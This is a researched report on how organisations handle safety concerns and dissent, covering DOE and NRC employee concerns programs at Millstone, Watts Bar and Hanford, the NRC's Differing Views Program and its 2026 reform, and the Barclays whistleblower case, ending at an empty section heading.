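The Department of Energy's contracts require the companies that run its sites to have employee concerns programs. Brouillette (2019), in *Department of Energy Order 442.1B, Department of Energy Employee Concerns Program*, announced the current order on these programs, which he had signed as deputy secretary that January to replace one from 2001. Under the procedure for the Hanford site, the department must assess each new contractor program within a year of approving its plan and at least every two years after that.

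The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear power plants, has no regulation requiring them to run a concerns program, though it does have one forbidding them to discriminate against workers who raise safety issues. In a May 1996 policy statement, it said that it expects every plant to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", a phrase the industry still uses. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) defines this as an environment in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their own management and with the NRC without fear of retaliation. Managers must also review those concerns promptly, rank them by importance to safety, resolve them and tell the employee the outcome.

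Workers at commercial plants can take a concern to the NRC without trying the company first. The NRC calls these reports allegations and counts them for each site. A steady flow of allegations suggests that workers do not trust the internal route, which gives a plant a practical reason to run a good program. At its own sites, however, the Department of Energy both oversees its contractors and is their customer. A Hanford technician who goes over his employer's head to the department is complaining to the organisation that set the schedule and the budget.

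### Millstone

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran three reactors at the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut. It already had a concerns program, and by its own account the program did not work. A company task group reported in 1991 that workers and managers did not trust each other. An outside contractor found in 1995 that the old culture had not been completely replaced. In January 1996 another internal review found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns rather than reward them, and that executives had never properly supported the program.

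The NRC reached the same view in September 1996, after its staff reviewed ten years of cases. They found "repeated instances of discrimination" and an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which they took as a sign that the company's own channels were failing. Workers believed that the managers responsible had not been properly disciplined. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper to the NRC's commissioners, acknowledged that the company had already identified all these problems and that they had continued.

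The NRC had unusual leverage because all three reactors were already shut down for technical reasons. On 24 October 1996 it ordered the company to fix its handling of employee concerns before restarting any reactor. The company had 60 days to submit a plan for resolving concerns and preventing retaliation, and 30 days to propose an independent organisation to oversee the plan. The overseer needed the NRC's approval, and none of its members could have worked on the Millstone activities under review. It would have free access to the site and had to report at least quarterly to the NRC and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the reports before the NRC saw them.

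The order also covered cases where a worker preferred to take a concern to the overseer. The overseer had to encourage the worker to tell the company. If the worker refused, the overseer had to suggest going to the NRC, and if the worker refused that too, the overseer had to report the concern to the NRC. The overseer could withhold the worker's name from the company but not from the NRC.

The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, whose team had experience with concerns programs at other nuclear plants. Both firms certified under oath that Little Harbor was financially independent. Their contract also barred Little Harbor from working at any site owned by the parent company, Northeast Utilities, for a year after the order ended, so that it could not give favorable reports in exchange for future business.

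Northeast rebuilt the program with help from a task force of employee volunteers. Its staff grew from three or four people to about 25, most of them contractors at first. A panel of employees monitored the program and reported to the head of the nuclear business. Even so, in the summer of 1997 managers punished two contractors in the motor-operated valve department, and the company later reversed the punishment as inappropriate. It then set up an Executive Review Board to check, before managers imposed discipline, whether it might be retaliation or might frighten others into silence. This safeguard catches retaliation before the worker loses anything, and other employers could copy it cheaply.

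### Judging whether Millstone had recovered

The company set four tests for restart. Employees had to be willing to raise concerns, managers had to resolve them, the concerns program had to handle what managers could not, and the company had to find and fix departments where people were afraid to speak. Little Harbor broke these tests into 12 attributes of a strong safety culture and graded each on a colour scale from red (a significant weakness) to green (world class), with three shades of yellow between them. Red or the lowest yellow meant the plant was not ready to restart.

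The grades relied heavily on structured interviews. Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, choosing them from every work group. It also read case files, sat in on intake meetings and investigated some retaliation claims itself. By April 1998 it judged that all four tests had been met. It reported that 88% of the people it had contacted would use the concerns program again, but this excludes anyone who was too afraid to use it in the first place.

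The number of reports was harder to interpret:

| Period | Concerns raised with the company | Allegations made to the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 71 |
| 1997 | 199 | 74 |
| January and February 1998 | 47 | 10 |

Allegations to the NRC rose slightly in 1997, to the highest total for any US nuclear plant site that year. The NRC's staff argued that this was not a sign of failure, since managers were urging people to speak up and reports to the company had doubled. The company received about four concerns for every three that reached the NRC in 1996, and nearly five for every one by early 1998. It judged about 55% of its concerns to be justified in both 1996 and 1997, so the extra concerns were no weaker than the earlier ones. That steady share is better evidence of recovery than the number of concerns sent to either the company or the NRC, although the company was assessing its own cases.

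The company's count of departments or groups with a poor climate fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine by March 1998. But the company had also stopped adding groups to the list if it caught the problem early, and the NRC's staff warned that the count might no longer be a useful measure.

The NRC's commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart on 15 June 1998, and it restarted in July. Oversight continued for several months to see whether the improvement would last with the reactor running. In January 1999, Travers recommended ending the oversight in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999). He cited a large fall in allegations over the previous four or five months but conceded that there was "still some fragility" in the programs. The commissioners agreed in March, with Chairman Shirley Ann Jackson dissenting in part, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record*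 (1999).

The company's 1996 dismissal of Millstone employees was still under review by a judge whom Jackson had appointed in late January 1999 (NRC, *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered*, 1999). The NRC's inspector general had questioned how the agency handled complaints about those dismissals. Travers also reported that the company wanted to keep Little Harbor on for periodic assessments, and that the NRC's staff did not object to changing the contract to allow it. The decision was understandable because local residents had asked for Little Harbor to stay, but it removed the ban on future work just as the ban was about to take effect. A later overseer might reasonably expect the same treatment.

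Millstone is the strongest evidence in this field that a failed program can recover, but its recovery would be expensive to imitate. The company could not sell power from the site until it satisfied the regulator, and Little Harbor remarked on the "extraordinary level of resources" involved. According to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*, the company also faced what was then the largest civil penalty in the agency's history and had changed its top management. Nobody can tell which of these pressures contributed most to the recovery, and few concerns programs are backed by any of them.

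### Watts Bar, where the program's own staff were afraid

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, runs the Watts Bar nuclear plant near Spring City, Tennessee. Its workers took 54 concerns to the NRC between 2012 and 2015, the second-highest total in the country, according to *Watts Bar Leads the Nation with Most Nuclear Plant Safety Complaints* (2016). On 23 March 2016 the NRC sent TVA a "chilled work environment" letter, a warning that fear of retaliation is keeping staff quiet.

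The letter concerned the operations department, whose staff run the reactor. The NRC (2016) said that some of them might not have felt free to raise safety concerns and that people outside the control room might have improperly influenced licensed operators. TVA had a concerns program throughout. The NRC found that managers had opportunities to notice the change in the plant's safety culture, through information from the program and other sources, but had not fully acknowledged it or acted on it. In its reply in April, TVA (2016) listed the program's effectiveness among the areas it had to address.

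TVA's inspector general then reviewed the program itself. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, the review found that 75% of the program's staff did not feel they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. TVA preferred to call the group's climate "degraded", but the inspector general rejected the distinction. The office was small, so this may be only a few people, but they were supposed to reassure everyone else, and employees who are worried about their jobs are unlikely to trust investigators with the same worry.

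The program had hired two outsiders to investigate the plant's climate in February 2016, a month before the NRC's letter. After mediation in June 2017, the NRC issued a confirmatory order, which makes a company's agreed commitments legally binding. TVA agreed to a long list of corrective actions. It was still briefing the NRC on its progress at a public meeting in October 2018, two and a half years after the letter, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. At Watts Bar, as at Millstone, an outside regulator had to force the company to act, and the regulator had noticed the problem partly because workers could bypass the company.

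### Hanford and Walter Tamosaitis

Walter Tamosaitis worked on Hanford's most troubled project, a plant that will turn radioactive waste from leaking underground tanks into glass and was priced at about $12 billion in 2013. He raised technical concerns about the plant's safety and argued that his career was essentially over from then on (King, 2013, *Let-Go Hanford Whistleblower Readies For Upcoming Court Battles*). In December 2011 he submitted a statement on protection for contractors' employees to a US Senate subcommittee. His employer laid him off in October 2013, after 44 years in the chemical and nuclear industries, while his retaliation case was pending before a federal appeals court. The company denied retaliation and eventually settled the case.

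Other people at the project had already given up on the official route. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that monitors the Energy Department's nuclear sites, investigated in 2011 and found that the department's concerns program for the project was ineffective. The program was supposed to be the independent alternative to the contractors' programs. One safety expert testified that employees did not use it and believed its staff would "bury issues", according to a passage of the board's report reproduced in *Employee Concerns Potential Advice Points*. The board also thought that budget and schedule pressure could influence the process.

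In *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that protections for the Department of Energy's contractor employees needed strengthening. Contractors run most of the department's facilities, and their employees far outnumber its own, but the main federal whistleblower law covers only government employees. The department therefore has its own process for contractor employees who suffer reprisals. The Department of Energy's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019) revised that process from October 2019. The department also replaced its order on concerns programs that year.

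Hanford rewrote its site procedure in 2021 to match the new order, and again in February 2024 after the department's headquarters reviewed the program there. The heads of six contractors signed the 2024 version in April 2025. The revisions give workers clear deadlines and a better idea of what to expect. The department is still in charge of both the work and the program, an arrangement that staff distrusted in 2011.

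### The Hanford Concerns Council

In 1992, after years of public fights over whistleblowers at Hanford, the state's environmental regulator asked the University of Washington to study how the site handled them. The study led to a different kind of intermediary, a council in which company representatives and whistleblower advocates worked on cases together. The most detailed account is *Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems* (Brock, 2013). Jonathan Brock, a professor at the university, was the council's founding chair, so he had both inside knowledge and a stake in its reputation.

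Ten council members normally sit on a case: three from the company involved, three from employee advocacy organisations, three neutrals with no ties to Hanford, and a neutral chair. None may be directly involved in the dispute. The council's charter, which the companies and the main advocacy group agreed and the Energy Department approved, restricts it to safety, health and environmental concerns. The council handles only bitter or complicated cases that the usual channels are unlikely to solve.

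The council first tries to keep the situation from getting worse, for example by arranging a temporary transfer so that the worker and supervisor don't see each other every day while the case is open. A small group with at least one company member, one advocate and one neutral member then gathers documents, interviews witnesses and consults experts. The group tries to agree on what happened without assigning blame, and drafts a solution for the full council. The solution might be to change a safety practice, move the worker to another job or assign a mentor to ease the worker's return to the old one. If the council finds that someone broke the law, it must report it.

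A recommendation needs the agreement of every member eligible to take part in the case. The company must then accept it, with minor exceptions, but the worker can refuse it and go to court. The company's own three representatives will already have agreed to any recommendation it has to accept. The advocates can also block a weak settlement, so the company's main concession is that it can't settle the matter without them.

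By about 2013 the council and its predecessor had received around 140 cases in 16 years and accepted about half. Brock reports that they resolved every case they accepted and that no worker had turned down a recommendation. He says similar disputes outside the council more often ended in six- or seven-figure settlements, large legal bills and lost jobs. Few council cases involved any payment, which he attributes to most workers wanting the problem fixed.

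The 100% success rate needs careful interpretation because the council chose its cases, and it probably chose those it thought it could help with. But it took only disputes that other channels seemed unlikely to resolve, so it was hardly picking easy ones. Brock's comparison with outside cases relies on his own observation and the council's records, with no independent check. He also counts a dispute as resolved if both sides accepted the recommendation, although a few relationships later soured again.

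The work on tank vapours shows the gap between accepting a recommendation and carrying it out. Workers at Hanford's waste tanks had complained for years about chemical fumes, and the council commissioned an expert panel, which reported in 2010. Brock says that the contractor, Washington River Protection Solutions, substantially adopted the recommendations and that this effectively ended years of conflict. But participants at a meeting recorded by the Hanford Advisory Board (2012) complained that follow-up on the council's report was slow, and that the site had dropped an earlier panel's requirement for a technician to be present whenever waste was moved. The same contractor fired Shelly Doss, an environmental specialist, in 2011 after she raised safety issues. Federal labour officials found this was illegal retaliation and ordered the company to rehire her and pay her more than $220,000.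 The two sides later settled, as reported in The Daily Herald's *Hanford whistleblower settles with contractor*.

Funding has been the council's weak point. The first version, the Hanford Joint Council, closed after eight years when it lost its corporate funding, according to the University of Washington, even though it claimed the same perfect record. Its successor began work about two years later. It is unclear whether the council still takes cases. The 2024 site procedure lists mediation, an ombudsman and neutral evaluation as ways to settle a concern, but does not mention the council. Anyone who wants to copy the model, including AI companies, would need to secure its funding before the first difficult case.

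## Formal dissent inside the US nuclear regulator

The NRC expects nuclear plants to listen to workers who raise safety concerns, and its own engineers can use its Differing Views Program when they think the agency has made a mistake. The program has two formal procedures. *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, a short NRC guide for staff, distinguishes them by timing. While a document is still a draft, an employee who helped to write or review it can file a non-concurrence, a formal statement of disagreement. Once the agency has settled its position, any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion.

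The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* uses an inspection at the Oconee plant in South Carolina as an example. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed the NRC's draft report on the inspection. Any of them could have recorded a non-concurrence next to their name, and the agency would have had to reply in writing. An inspector outside the group had to wait for the final report and then file an opinion. Someone unhappy with the reply to their non-concurrence can also file an opinion later.

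### How an opinion moves through the agency

The NRC (2023) set out its rules for differing professional opinions in Management Directive 10.159. The agency has since shortened the process, but the 2023 version shows most clearly how the model is supposed to work.

Suppose an NRC engineer believes that a test the agency has approved for backup pumps misses a common fault. She should first raise the problem with her supervisor or the managers responsible for the test. If that fails, she sends the manager of the Differing Views Program a form that identifies the position she disputes, explains why she thinks it is wrong and what could happen if the agency keeps it, and proposes alternatives. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. She can also suggest colleagues for the review panel. The agency lets her prepare the form during working hours.

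She cannot file anonymously. If she wants to keep her name from the others involved, a manager can submit the opinion for her and relay messages. The agency warns that this may not always protect her identity, partly because the public can request its records under freedom of information law.

The program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement then have 10 business days to decide whether the opinion qualifies. They turn away personnel grievances, allegations of misconduct, and issues the agency has already considered, unless there is significant new information. The program manager may spend another 10 business days trying to broker an agreement between the engineer and the official who will decide the case.

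If they do not agree, the program manager sets up a panel, normally of three people, in consultation with the enforcement director, the deciding official and the engineer. One member should come from the engineer's list if she gave one. The chair must be a senior executive or senior adviser, normally from another office, and cannot be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with her, so that it reviews the question she asked. It then examines records, interviews people and writes a report, without considering her qualifications or motives.

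The panel only advises, and the head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, decides. This is the weakest part of the design, because the official is judging a challenge to their own office's work. The main safeguard is that the official must explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow, so overruling the panel without a good reason would leave an embarrassing record.

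The goals for each stage add up to 135 business days, or more than six months, including 75 for the panel's report. An employee who is unhappy with the decision then has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. The goal for the appeal is another 77 business days, and it does not require a new panel. Contractors cannot appeal. Throughout the process, the employee must carry out any work that follows from the agency's decision, even if she still thinks it is wrong.

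While a case is open, only people who need the file can see it. When it closes, the engineer can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without her name. The official who decided the case has the final say on what to release. An internal website lists all closed cases so that other staff can learn the outcome.

Unlike English guardians and employee concerns programs, the NRC's procedure handles only professional disagreements over technical, legal or policy judgements. The dissenter normally signs her name, so the panel can question her and she can correct its misunderstandings. She is also entitled to an answer with reasons, which an organizational ombuds never provides. The procedure therefore helps employees who think speaking up is pointless, but does little for those who fear retaliation, since their managers usually know who they are. It suits organizations whose experts disagree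 about evidence, which could include AI companies, but only if dissenters can expect to keep their careers.

### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon plant

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. After the Shoreline fault was discovered offshore in 2008, the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), studied the local geology. In his *Differing Professional Opinion*, Peck explained that PG&E's 2011 report found three local faults capable of shaking the ground much harder than the "safe shutdown earthquake" in the plant's design. The plant must be able to survive that earthquake and still shut down safely.

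Peck argued that PG&E was therefore running the reactors outside the terms of their licence and needed a licence amendment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, he found that PG&E had not fully evaluated whether the Shoreline fault could damage vital equipment, and that its related studies used methods the NRC did not accept. He noted no immediate or significant safety issue in his summary but warned that operating outside the design erodes safety margins, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*.

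In an email included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, Peck wrote that his opinion was "really not about seismic technical issues" and that he had assumed all the earthquake calculations were correct. He objected that the NRC was not enforcing its own licence requirements, and he thought the same problem could arise with flooding or any other hazard. A panel of earthquake specialists could therefore have assessed the seismic issues well without addressing his complaint.

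Peck had already tried a non-concurrence when he filed his opinion on 19 July 2013. The program manager accepted the opinion on 31 July and sent it to Eric Leeds, whose office had established the position Peck disputed. Under the rules at the time, Leeds was responsible for setting up the panel. Peck objected to one proposed member, who worked in the same division as the specialist largely responsible for the agency's position. He said the specialist had reported him to the inspector general over the dispute, and that the inspector general had cleared him. The final panel, formed on 3 September, left out that member but included someone else from the same division. Peck seemed willing to accept this as long as the specialist had no input. The 2023 directive improved on this by having the program manager set up the panel.

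Leeds took 302 calendar days to reach a decision, after four extensions, when the goal at the time was 120. The reasons for the delay included a government shutdown, the complexity of the issue and slow receipt of information from PG&E. New Times, a local newspaper, reported that the panel ruled against Peck. The agency still held that the plant's licence covered the strongest shaking the Shoreline fault could produce. Peck appealed on 23 June 2014, and the executive director rejected the appeal on 9 September.

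The agency did not require the licence amendment Peck wanted. Its main concession was to publish the case file, as he had asked. NRC staff hurried to get the file online on 10 September because they expected heavy public interest in the decision, according to emails released by the NRC (2014). By then the Associated Press had reported on Peck's opinion (Friends of the Earth, *Diablo Canyon secret document details federal safety alarm*, 2014).

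In *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014), Friends of the Earth accused the agency of suppressing the opinion for more than a year. The NRC's rules kept all open cases confidential, so it was not treating Peck unusually. But this meant that people living near the plant could not learn from the agency that its former inspector there doubted the reactors' legal basis for operating. The secrecy would have mattered much less if the NRC had met its 120-day goal.

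The Union of Concerned Scientists thought Peck was right, but Peck himself was more restrained. A few days after losing his appeal, he wrote in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (Peck, 2014) that the agency had carefully considered his recommendations. He still worked there as a technical instructor.

### Whether dissenters pay for it

The NRC's inspector general surveys the whole workforce every few years, with 2,269 respondents in 2005, 3,404 in 2009 and 2,981 in 2012. In *Fission Stories #194*, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that awareness of the two procedures rose from 82% in 2005 to 91% in 2012. About 15% of staff said they would not file a differing professional opinion, and nearly a fifth thought doing so would hurt their careers. Only 61% thought staff could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.

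The group compared these results with a survey at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where workers had found serious damage to the reactor vessel in 2002. At the plant, 70% felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the formal procedures. The NRC had kept Davis-Besse closed until 2004, partly because of the plant's safety culture. The comparison is a little unfair to the NRC, because filing a formal dissent takes more courage than raising a concern with a manager. But the NRC can keep a plant shut until its culture improves, and nobody has similar power over the NRC.

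The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in a later summary, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, that only 15% of staff *would* use the opinion program. This seems to reverse the earlier figure.

The inspector general's surveys mostly measure what staff expect to happen if they file an opinion, since few respondents have ever filed one. A 2014 report by the Office of Enforcement covered staff who had filed formal objections, and its results were much worse. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of the participants reported poor performance reviews afterwards. Some 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed out on promotion and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before making a decision. These percentages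 probably come from a small number of people, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. However, the inspector general's office substantiated several of the claims about performance reviews.

In January 2018 the NRC circulated an internal study of reprisal and its chilling effect on staff. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) identifies the author as Renee Pedersen, who had managed both dissent procedures for years and had handled Peck's case. The study drew on staff surveys, a focus group from several offices, data on reprisal and feedback from people who had filed.

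The version in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) concludes that perceived reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns, but states that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a chilled work environment. Lochbaum, a longtime critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists, drew the opposite conclusion, as his title shows. Pedersen's more cautious reading fits the evidence, which consists largely of perceptions. She also argued that perceptions do real damage. An employee whose training is cancelled for an unrelated reason may believe it was punishment for dissenting, and colleagues who hear the story may decide to keep quiet.

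The released study does not give the number of dissenters who answered its confidential survey. The NRC blacked out their response rates and answers because it had surveyed so few that readers might have been able to identify them. Lochbaum appealed the redactions to the NRC two days later. Any organisation that copies this model will have the same difficulty, because a procedure with few users, all known by name, is hard to evaluate without exposing them.

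The executive director ordered follow-up work in June 2018, and Congress required the NRC to report on its progress. The 2023 directive drew on the study. It tells managers to make sure that performance appraisals do not penalize employees for using the program, and it lists where employees can complain if they are penalized.

### The shorter process of 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up the deployment of nuclear power. The act required the NRC to consider changing its dissent process so that the effect on decisions and schedules would match the safety significance of the issue. In May 2025 the president ordered wider reform of the agency. That July the NRC described its new approach to Congress in *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an outside group, also urged the NRC to answer dissenting opinions faster and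 create ways to resolve them without escalation. The agency launched the revised program on 6 March 2026, with even shorter targets, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

| Procedure | Before the reform | Plan of July 2025 | Target from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days on average | 20 days | 11 to 15 business days |
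| Differing professional opinion | Goal of 135 business days | 30 days | 11 to 21 business days |

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer. He said the agency had been slow to resolve these cases and that many were not very important for safety. "We don't want to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important," he said. He also said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. Staff assigned to a case will now work on nothing else until they finish, and will first check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. Both changes should save time without disadvantaging the dissenter.

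The biggest change is a screening tool that rates each issue by its safety significance. Under the 2025 plan, staff record low-rated issues and close them with no further action. Medium-rated issues lead to a review of possible gaps in the rules or breaches of them. High-rated issues move to other agency processes, such as the one for urgent safety problems.

The obvious objection is that whoever applies the tool decides how much attention a dissent receives before anyone has reviewed it. The two sides often disagree about safety significance itself. Under the 2023 directive, the engineer gave her own rating, and an accepted opinion normally went to a panel if informal talks failed. Now a low rating can end the case. Peck's opinion might have rated low if the screener had accepted the agency's view that the plant could withstand the fault, but it would have belonged in the medium group if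 the screener had accepted Peck's view that PG&E was breaching its licence.

The new timetable is also untested on hard cases. The NRC's two pilots took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences. For Peck's opinion, 21 business days from acceptance would have ended on 29 August 2013, five days before he had a panel. Full-time work on the case would have shortened some of the delays, but the panel would still have needed information from PG&E.

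The July 2025 plan also abolished appeals. The NRC argued that staff had filed 63 opinions since 2008 and appealed 25 of them, and only one appeal had changed the outcome. That is little benefit for the effort involved, but appeals that reuse the first panel's report are unlikely to change the outcome, and officials may take more care with decisions that a superior could overturn. Without an appeal, nobody inside the program has a clear duty to correct a bad rating. Staff filed fewer than four opinions a year, so the agency could probably handle appeals limited to the rating. Dissenters can still take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress.

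## Whistleblowers' champions at UK banks and the Barclays case

Regulators expect large UK banks and insurers to have a board-level whistleblowers' champion. This is a much bigger job than that of the hospital "champions" who point staff to a guardian. The best-known test of the role came within months of its creation, when the chief executive of Barclays tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter.

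### The rule

The whistleblowers' champion role came out of the inquiries that followed the financial crisis. In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called for a significant shift in the industry's attitude to whistleblowing. New rules followed in October 2015 from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. Firms had to appoint a champion by 7 March 2016 and put the other arrangements in place by 7 September.

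The rules originally covered banks, building societies and credit unions with more than £250 million in assets, plus larger insurers, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA introduces new whistleblowing rules*. The current rules, in the FCA handbook chapter *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, still exempt small deposit-takers, and other firms may adopt them as best practice.

The FCA expects the champion to be a non-executive director, someone who sits on the board but does not manage the business. A firm without a non-executive director need not appoint one just for this role. Under the FCA's handbook, the champion should have authority, independence, enough information to do the job and access to independent legal advice. Executives would struggle to be independent, since many serious concerns are about decisions they made or approved. At banks, the role also falls under the Senior Managers Regime,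 which makes named individuals answerable to the regulators for particular parts of the business.

The regulators first proposed a larger role for the champion. Many respondents to the consultation said some of the tasks did not suit a non-executive, so the FCA narrowed the role in its final rules. A sizeable minority thought existing oversight was enough and banks did not need a champion.

Suppose an analyst believes her bank is hiding losses on its loans. The bank must be able to handle her report even if she stays anonymous. It must assess the report, pass it to a regulator where appropriate, keep a record and, where feasible, tell her the result. It must take reasonable steps to stop anyone from victimising her. She can also go straight to the FCA or the PRA. Any settlement agreement she signs must state that she remains free to make a legally protected disclosure.

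The champion is responsible for the integrity, independence and effectiveness of these arrangements, including the protection against victimisation. The champion oversees the preparation of a report on the system, which the board must receive at least once a year. The bank must also tell the FCA promptly if it contests and loses an employment tribunal case over its treatment of a whistleblower. But the champion "need not" handle disclosures day to day, so the analyst's case may reach the champion only as a line in a summary. The rule does not entitle the analyst to a meeting with the champion or to the champion's support.

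### Staley's search for the author

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays on 1 December 2015. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) describes most of what happened the following summer. A team in Barclays' compliance department received reports, decided whether they counted as whistleblowing and arranged investigations. The bank's policy allowed it to try to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if it found the allegations both false and malicious.

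On 21 June 2016 a board member received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term institutional shareholder. The letter raised personal concerns about a newly hired executive, and questioned how Barclays had recruited him and how Staley had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. The compliance department opened a whistleblowing case, but Staley did not know this at the time. Two days later he told the board that the issues were historic, that he had not made the hiring decision and that the executive was still a good hire. He also emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank, and discussed it with another on 26 June. Both knew the executive, and Staley wanted them to support him if the letter became public.

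On 24 June, the bank's New York office received a second letter raising similar concerns, from people who said they were Barclays employees. Staley recognised that the whistleblowing policy might protect them and did not try to identify them. He thought the same people had probably written both letters, but believed they worked at his former employer. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to find out who John Q. Public was. If the same people had written both letters and did work at Barclays, the search would also expose the staff he had decided not to identify.

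The next day Staley met the heads of compliance and human resources, the general counsel and his own chief of staff. They told him that the letters might count as whistleblowing and that he should not try to identify the authors. He was frustrated but accepted the advice. The whistleblowing team told the security department that tracing an anonymous author was unacceptable, and the search stopped.

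On 7 July Staley's office asked whether the letters were whistleblowing, and the team confirmed that they were. Neither Staley nor his office could later remember whether anyone had told him this. On 8 July the compliance department told him by phone that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated, though the investigation was still open. It also said that it would not try to identify an author in these circumstances. Staley took this to mean that the John Q. Public letter no longer counted as whistleblowing and that he could decide what to do about it. He did not check this or mention his plans.

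On 11 July Staley told the security department that he had received clearance to resume the search. He told nobody on the board or in the compliance, legal or human resources departments. A Barclays employee in the United States enlisted outside contacts, and by 27 July they had found out when and where the sender bought the postage and how much it cost. The security department then tried to get video footage of the purchase. On 3 August it told Staley that it could not obtain the footage or identify the author. He asked whether the bank could reply to the author instead, and on 5 August he was told that it could not.

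New York's Department of Financial Services later gave a less favourable account of Staley and his colleagues' conduct in the same weeks. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) reports the regulator's finding that the head of the whistleblowing team had told Staley that the letters were whistleblowing and that none of the narrow exceptions applied. He thought Staley had agreed to stop the search, but it resumed three days later. The compliance department had not written down the warnings. The bank's analyst had obtained a US postal inspector's help by describing the letter as "a threat to the bank" that involved potential crime, though it concerned the hiring of an executive.

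The board found out about the search in early 2017, though the FCA did not explain how in its notice. The board then started its own investigation, and Barclays told the UK regulators in March, according to the PRA's *Written Notice* (2018). The regulators opened an investigation in April. Staley apologised to the board. By then the whistleblowing team had closed its cases on both letters after finding the allegations unsubstantiated.

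### Why the regulators found carelessness

On 11 May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Staley a total of £642,430, roughly 14% of his annual income of about £4.6 million. Each regulator set its fine at 10% of that income, then took off 30% because he had settled early. It was the first case the two regulators had brought under the Senior Managers Regime. Barclays also clawed back £500,000 of his bonus, according to Hamblin, but he kept his job.

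The FCA, in its joint announcement with the PRA, said that Staley had breached the duty to act with due skill, care and diligence but not the duty to act with integrity. Several facts supported the lesser finding. The letter's writer claimed to be a shareholder, and until September 2016 the bank's policy protected only employees. Staley had stopped when colleagues told him to, and he gained nothing personally. The FCA also accepted that he had misunderstood the call of 8 July. It concluded that he had been negligent because he had a conflict of interest, as the letter was partly about him, and should have stayed away from the investigation and explicitly asked the experts before acting.

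This finding was arguably lenient. Four senior colleagues had warned Staley less than two weeks before he resumed the search, and he then told the security department that he had clearance, which nobody had given him. He had also heard on 8 July that the compliance department would not look for the author. But someone who honestly believed the decision was now his might have described that as clearance. Because Staley settled, no tribunal tested which account was more plausible. In July 2025 the FCA banned him from senior roles in the industry over a separate matter, a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

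The regulators did not fine Barclays, but they required it to report on whistleblowing for each year from 2018 to 2020. It had to list every whistleblowing case against a senior manager or director, every attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower and every complaint of retaliation. Its champion normally had to sign a certificate each year confirming that the figures were accurate, that the systems complied with the PRA's rules and that senior managers and directors had completed their whistleblowing training. The regulators said these were the first requirements of their kind. The requirements gave the champion a reason to ask specifically about attempts to identify whistleblowers, which the general rule had not done.

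New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million on 18 December 2018 and began overseeing its whistleblowing program, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). It did not fine Staley, but its case covered more than his conduct. Hamblin reports that Barclays had exempted its most senior managers and its board members from the yearly whistleblowing training. According to KYC360's *New Lessons from the Barclays Whistleblowing Case*, the regulator also faulted the board for failing to keep Staley out of the investigation and said that a senior figure had spoken dismissively within the bank about people who complained anonymously. Superintendent Maria Vullo said that Staley's conduct had made it possible that "employees might doubt that it was safe to escalate issues of concern", according to City AM's *Barclays fined $15m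 by US authorities over whistleblower unmasking scandal*.

### What the champion could have stopped

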